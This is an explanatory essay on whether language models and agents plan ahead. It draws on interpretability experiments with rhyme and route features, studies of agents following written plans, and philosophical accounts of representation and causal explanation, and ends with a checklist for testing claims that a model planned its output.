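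The agent's behaviour also suggests that a learned association can compete with its stated goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. They suspect the agent had learned from texts about games that keys mean progress.

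### How far ahead, and in how much detail

The tool-call probes predict across the longest distance in tokens. In the groups that Esakkiraja and colleagues compared, the unsteered reasoning averaged between about 160 and 1,060 tokens, and the probes predicted whether the model would call a tool at the end of it. But that choice contains at most one bit of information, so predicting it hundreds of tokens early is not evidence that the model has planned the tokens in between. An exact sequence of five moves in four directions can contain up to ten bits, and the grid decoder seldom recovered the whole sequence. In the cosine problem the model worked back only one step, but researchers could trace how it did so.

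### Plans in writing

Written plans can cover more steps, and anyone can read them, but the agent may not follow them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs, across four models, of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Its standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers removed this plan, cut or added phases, changed their order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

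They measured how closely each run followed the plan by combining three scores:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the right sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is about 0.63, even though it skipped half of the plan.

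Compliance with the plan varied between models. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but added others, while GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Runs that fixed the bug generally followed the plan more closely. But a high compliance score does not show that the written plan caused the behaviour, because agents given no plan still followed a workflow from their training that partly overlapped with the standard one. The plan did make a difference, since agents without it fixed fewer bugs.

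A plan can also affect an agent that seems to ignore it. Removing a phase from the instructions lowered performance even for agents that usually skipped that phase. Repeating the plan reduced violations and improved results, which suggests that its influence fades as the run goes on. Adding sensible extra phases could make results worse when those phases did not match how the model usually worked, and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average.

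The developers wrote these plans, so the experiments show how agents treat instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) examines plans written by a model. It distinguishes failures in which the agent departs from its declared plan from those in which it follows a plan that does not suit the task. In one setup, a planner writes the plan and passes it to an executor that can depart from it.

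Deleting a plan that the model wrote is a weak test of whether the text controls the later steps, because the model may form the same plan again from the task. Its actions could then stay the same even if it would normally have followed the text. Replacing the plan with a different workable one is more informative. If the original plan is to repair the parser first and the replacement is to start with the file reader, an agent that follows the written plan should open the file reader. If it opens the parser anyway, the task, a trained routine or a plan in its activations influenced that step more than the written plan did.

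## When a detected plan explains the behaviour

A researcher who replaces a written plan can read what she has changed, but a plan in a model's activations is a list of numbers that she has to interpret as meaning "rabbit". She could report that these numbers caused the line to end as it did without calling them a plan. Calling them a plan explains more only if the fact that they specify "rabbit" helps explain what the model writes.

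### What calling a state a representation adds

William Ramsey posed the general problem in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) and called it the *job description challenge*. Someone who calls an inner state a representation should describe what it does in the system that makes it one, just as someone who calls an organ a pump can describe what it does that makes it a pump. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws two constraints from Ramsey's discussion. An answer should fit familiar representations such as maps, and it should be neither so strict that it excludes useful cases nor so loose that almost everything qualifies.

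Ramsey's main target is the *receptor*, a state that something in the surroundings reliably activates. Many scientists treat such a state as representing whatever activates it. But the immune system also responds reliably to infections, and few people would say its job is to represent them. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter published online in 2009, Ramsey accepts that classical computational theories can meet the challenge, and contrasts them with theories that rely on receptors. According to Mark Sprevak, Ramsey thinks researchers could call most of these states causal relays or dispositions instead, and their science would continue much as before. Sprevak and several other philosophers think this dismissal is too quick. Still, a probe that decodes "rabbit" at the line break has so far found only a reliable correlation, which a receptor would also show.

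Ward points out that this debate has mostly concerned states that carry information about the world, whereas plans are *directive* states, which shape what a system does. The risk with directive states is mistaking mere *triggers*, which reliably bring about one particular behaviour, for representations. For example, a muscle tends to contract when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, but the firing does not represent an order to contract. Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours when conditions vary.

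Her proposal helps separate plans from trained habits. A state that always sets off the phrase "in the middle of the night" is a trigger. By contrast, the "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku led to the same ending through different wording, with a comparison to a starving rabbit after one first line and a lone white rabbit on a moonlit path after another.

We also need a way to decide what a state represents. The state at the line break may correlate with the coming "rabbit", with the "carrot" already in the prompt, and with gardens in general. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from a system's *task function*, a result that the system produces robustly and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. On his account, roughly, a state represents something if its correlation with that thing helps to explain how the system performs this function.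 A model that has learned to finish couplets succeeds when its second line ends on a fitting rhyme. The state's correlation with "rabbit" helps to explain that success, but its correlation with gardens does not.

### Harding's tests for language models

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas like Shea's into experiments. She asks whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, whether the system uses that information to perform its task, and whether the activations can misrepresent the property. She treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a strict definition, and thinks activations can meet them to different degrees.

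A successful probe is enough to show information. To show use, the researcher makes the property harder to read, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output gets worse. If h is the hidden state, a(h) the altered state, g a probe for the property and k a probe for some other property, the alteration should satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)) and k(a(h)) ≈ k(h)

H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. If the probe gives "rabbit" 90% and "habit" 10% before the change and 50% each afterwards, H rises from about 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The first condition should hold for every probe that could plausibly read the state the way the rest of the network does, and the second for every other property. Nobody can check them all, so Harding suggests training several probes for each and treating them as a sample.

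Both conditions guard against misreading the result of an intervention. If the probe does not capture how the network reads the property, the intervention may fail even though the network uses the information. This probably explains why steering a Sokoban agent's steps worked much better once researchers found the right channels. The intervention may also succeed for the wrong reason if it disturbs another property. Changing a poem's rhyme can change its subject, for example, so Ma and Rui used pairs of words with similar meanings, such as "fright" and "fear".

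Harding adds that the output has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the output may be worse, but not in the expected way, because "was" is also singular.

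Her example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. If so, altering the activations so that probes classify it as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. Hanna and Ameisen similarly boosted the features for "accountant" in models that had wrongly preferred "a", which made "an" more likely.

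Harding's tests need two adjustments for plans. She tests for properties of the input, so the researcher can look up the right answer. A planned word belongs to an output that does not exist yet, so the standard for a plan is whether the model fulfils it. What counts as success is also less clear because, as Harding notes, developers train language models in several stages with different objectives. For example, a model's second line could accurately predict what a mediocre poet would write but make a bad couplet.

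### Choosing the right level of detail

On James Woodward's account, X causes Y if there are circumstances in which changing X, and nothing else, would change Y. Many descriptions of a hidden state can pass this test at once. In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) argues that true causal claims can differ in how well they explain, and one such difference is *proportionality*. A proportional explanation cites a cause with the right amount of detail for its effect. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. The card's scarlet colour did cause the peck, but "the card was red" explains it better, because a crimson card would have had the same effect.

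The same reasoning helps decide what a plan specifies. If a researcher edits the state at the line break, and replacing "rabbit" with "habit" does not change the endings but switching to a different sound does, the state is a plan for a sound. Calling it a plan for "rabbit" would add irrelevant detail. If replacing "rabbit" with "habit" reliably changes the ending, calling the state a plan for a sound is too vague.

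Woodward also discusses when the finer details can be ignored, which he calls *conditional irrelevance*. Let d stand for everything about the hidden state that the word "rabbit" leaves out. The details are irrelevant to the ending if

P(ending | set plan to "rabbit" and details to d)

is the same for every d. In practice it will only be roughly the same. This is the best answer to the suggestion that relays would do just as well. A researcher who knows only the numbers has to work out each new pattern's effect separately, while one who knows that two different patterns both specify "rabbit" can predict that they will lead to the same ending.

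Woodward's third consideration is *stability*, or how widely a causal relation holds. The "accountant" features favour "an" when a sentence already calls for an article, but rarely do so in the middle of a story. They therefore explain the model's use of "an" when an article is already due, but would mislead anyone who used them to predict what it writes mid-story.

### Five questions

These accounts, together with the definition of a plan, suggest five questions to ask about a state that someone has detected:

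1. Is the state about something not yet produced?
2. Can it be changed separately from the rest of the system?
3. Does it select the earlier steps?
4. Can it be wrong or go unfulfilled?
5. Does citing it predict the results of interventions that the best rival explanation does not?

The question about earlier steps is based on Ramsey's challenge and Ward's answer to it, and Shea's account helps determine what the state is about. Harding's tests cover separate change and failure, and Woodward's account applies mainly to the comparison with rivals. There is an objection to each question.

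Egan's *How to think about mental content* asks what part, if any, an assigned content plays in explanation. One way to find out is to compare the predictions that different labels lead to. Suppose one researcher labels a feature "rabbit" and another labels it "small animals". If they strengthen it in twenty new poems, the first expects rabbits and the second expects some mice and squirrels as well. One label will predict better, so the label contributes to the explanation. A critic who denies that any state is really about a later word might call "rabbit" a gloss added by the interpreter. The choice between two labels is such a gloss if they would never lead to different predictions.

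Requiring a state that can be changed separately could miss a distributed plan. A search for single features, such as that of Nainani and colleagues, has this weakness. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect when they replaced one attention head at a time in Gemma-3-27B, even though a group of five carries the rhyme to the line break. The requirement should therefore allow a state with several parts, if the researcher can name them and change them as a group. A plan that nobody could alter without altering everything else would still fail this requirement. Researchers could then conclude only that they had found no explicitly represented plan, which is a weaker claim than that the model does not plan.

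An intermediate cause can influence earlier steps without selecting them because they lead to a particular outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining a mechanism often involves identifying the factors between its input and its output. A feature that represents "this is the second line of a poem" is such a factor. It may well help to select the word "like", but not because "like" leads to any particular ending. To show that a state selects steps because of the outcome they lead to, a researcher has to change the state's content and find that the steps change to suit the new outcome.

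Some very simple devices still pass this test. A thermostat's dial specifies a temperature that the room has not reached, and turning the dial changes what the heating does, so the dial counts as holding a tiny plan. This seems acceptable because the dial's setting helps explain why the heating is on.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) builds on criteria close to Harding's but doesn't require a representation to be capable of error, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. For plans, though, the requirement prevents a circular explanation. If a researcher defines the planned word as whatever the model eventually writes, no plan can fail, and "it wrote *rabbit* because it planned *rabbit*" is true by definition. She has to use other texts to establish which word the state specifies, and then she can find lines in which the state specifies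 "rabbit" but the model ends with another word. To show that a plan failed, the words before the ending should still lead towards "rabbit", because a model without a plan would miss that ending too.

The last objection is that an intervention can create a plan where there was none, just as a poet who normally improvises could write towards "green" if someone handed her the word. Ma and Rui raise this possibility for their own result, and suggest further experiments to find out whether the model normally uses the rhyme at the line break or responds to it only when someone has inserted it. Because insertion shows only what the model can do with a state, a researcher who wants to know what it usually does should weaken the state the model formed itself, or swap states of natural strength between ordinary poems. She should also check that, in unaltered runs, differences in the state correlate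 with differences in the wording.

### What an enactivist would reply

An enactivist who denies that basic minds have content could accept the results of every experiment described here. She would probably say that using the word "about" in the first question assumes what she disputes, and that answering the other four shows only that a state has a particular influence. She might restate the finding without the word "about" by saying that when this group of features is active, the model tends to write lines that end in "rabbit", with different wording leading up to it in different poems.

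This restatement predicts the same results as the original, so only the dispute about content remains. That dispute matters to the philosophy of mind, but no test on the couplet would settle it, and the explanation of the line does not depend on it.

The other enactivist claim, that the model responds afresh to the text at each step, is empirical. The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet are evidence against it, but it remains untested for many models and kinds of text.

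### Six cases

| Case | About something not yet produced? | Separately changeable? | Selects earlier steps? | Can fail? | Predicts more than the best rival? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt governor | No, the angle tracks present speed | Yes | No | Yes, it can lag | No | No explicitly represented plan |
| Rhyme decodable at the line break but unused | It correlates with the rhyme | Yes, with almost no effect | No | Nothing uses it, so no clear standard | No | Information only |
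| "Accountant" features | Yes | Yes, as a group | Yes, "an" | Yes | Yes | A plan, one word ahead |
| "Rabbit" features | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the poems studied | A plan for the line |
| Gemma-3-27B line break | At least a rhyme sound | Yes | Not tested there | Yes | Not yet | Controls the rhyme, plan unproven |
| Sokoban route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A plan, many moves ahead |

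Lifting the governor's arms by hand would close the throttle. But the arms would not specify a future speed, and a given angle always produces the same throttle opening. In Ward's terms, their effect on the throttle looks like a trigger's.

Llama-3.1-70B is one of the models in which the rhyme can be decoded at the line break but isn't used there. Probes at the line break predict the rhyme well, but replacing the state there in every layer produced the new rhyme in only 2 of 100 lines. The state therefore meets Harding's requirement of information but not her requirement of use. This conclusion applies only to the line break, since the same model responds strongly to changes at the last word of the first line.

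The strongest alternative explanation for the "accountant" features was that they push directly towards "an", with no step that fits the article to the noun. Freezing the intermediate features gave evidence against this. Hanna and Ameisen also measured how much of the influence on the output passed through the planning features. The share was higher when a model correctly wrote "an" than when it failed to. For "a", the difference was smaller and went the other way, so the plan explains "an" much better than "a". The plan is also very short, and its circuit differs from the one Qwen-3 uses for rhymes, so a model that plans its articles may not plan anything else.

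The "rabbit" features are the best example of a longer plan in a language model. Suppressing the features that the model had formed on its own changed both the ending and the comparison that led to it, so the intervention did not simply create the plan. This conclusion applies only to the poems that the researchers examined closely.

The line break in Gemma-3-27B is harder to judge. Ma and Rui call it a causally active planning site, which fits their definition because replacing the state there redirects the rhyme. But they did not test whether the replacement also changes the words between the line break and the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that this model's wording suits its rhymes, but they chose whichever position worked best for each test, so their result may not apply to the line break. The state at the line break could still be a copied sound that the model uses only at the end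 of the line.

The evidence is most complete for the Sokoban route. Bush and colleagues could read the route square by square and redirect the agent by editing it, and later work traced the weights that extend it. The route also meets Ward's condition. A stored push to the right requires the agent to stand to the left of the box, and how the agent gets there depends on where it starts. A rule of thumb that reacted only to the present board would not predict that editing the stored route at a distant square changes the agent's next few steps.

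### What a null result supports

If a researcher alters a state and the line stays the same, that is evidence against the state containing the kind of plan her intervention would have changed. Before she concludes more, she has to consider several other reasons for the result.

The set of identified features may be incomplete, as it may have been in the poems where Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word. Hanna and Ameisen say their automatic rule for finding rhyme features is fairly precise but misses many, partly because Qwen-3 represents the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme separately. An intervention that changes only some of the relevant features may be too weak to change the ending.

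The researcher may also have chosen the wrong position. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the comma between the last word and the line break had almost no effect. Patching the word or the line break could control the rhyme, so a test of the comma alone would have missed both positions.

Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose two positions each carry the planned rhyme, and the model rhymes 80% of the time if at least one is intact but only 10% of the time if both are damaged. Damaging one position at a time would then have no effect. Gemma-3-27B behaved much like this when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word and the line break. Ma and Rui patched the opening words of the second line, one position at a time but in every layer, and never obtained the new rhyme. This shows that none of those positions controls the rhyme alone, but the model could still have a plan at that stage, because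 later positions could still read the original rhyme word.

*Self-repair* occurs when later parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. If a feature normally adds 3 points to the score for "rabbit", and a later layer restores 2 of them when the feature is removed, the score falls by only 1 point. That drop shows how much the model depends on the feature, but underestimates how much the feature usually contributes. Researchers can detect self-repair by recording what the later layers do after the removal. Replacing "rabbit" with another word may also be more informative than deleting it, because a deletion leaves a gap that other parts can fill.

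Finally, the experiment may have been too small. Ma and Rui replaced MLP outputs at Gemma-3-27B's line break and obtained no new rhymes in 100 lines. If the lines were independent, the true rate of new rhymes would probably be below 4%, but they came from only five pairs of prompts. If a site controlled the rhyme after only a third of first lines, five randomly chosen pairs would all show no effect with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

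A null result is strongest when the same method has worked at another position in the same model. In Qwen3-32B, patching the line break almost never changed the rhyme, while patching the last word with the same prompts usually did. Since patching can change the model's rhyme, the null result is good evidence that the line break does not control it.

### Judging a new claim

Someone who reads or makes a claim that a model planned its output can work through these steps:

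1. Write down what the state is supposed to specify, where it is, and which earlier words or actions it should affect. Name the best rival explanation and an intervention for which the two predict different results.
2. Check that the content is readable on new prompts, and that reading it from the state works better than guessing it from the text.
3. Replace the content with an alternative that the prompt does not suggest, at a strength that occurs naturally. Compare this with random changes of the same size, and check that the subject and the grammar have survived.
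4. Measure the ending and the steps before it separately. Then remove the intervention and the original constraint, and test whether the new steps still favour the new ending.
5. Weaken the state that the model formed by itself, to find out whether the model normally relies on it.
6. Run the intervention that separates the plan from its best rival.
7. If nothing changes, repeat the test somewhere it should succeed, try neighbouring positions, and change suspected backups together.

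Researchers should report how many prompts they tried and how many they analysed, and explain how they chose the layer, position and strength of the intervention. They should also state how often the outcome appeared without any intervention, how often the output became incoherent, and how much results varied between prompts rather than between repeated samples from the same prompt. Their conclusion should state the model, the kind of text, how far ahead the plan reached, and whether it specified a word, a sound or a sequence of steps. "Gemma-3-27B plans its poems" is a much broader claim than "replacing the state at the line break redirected the rhyme in 63% of lines, from five pairs of prompts".
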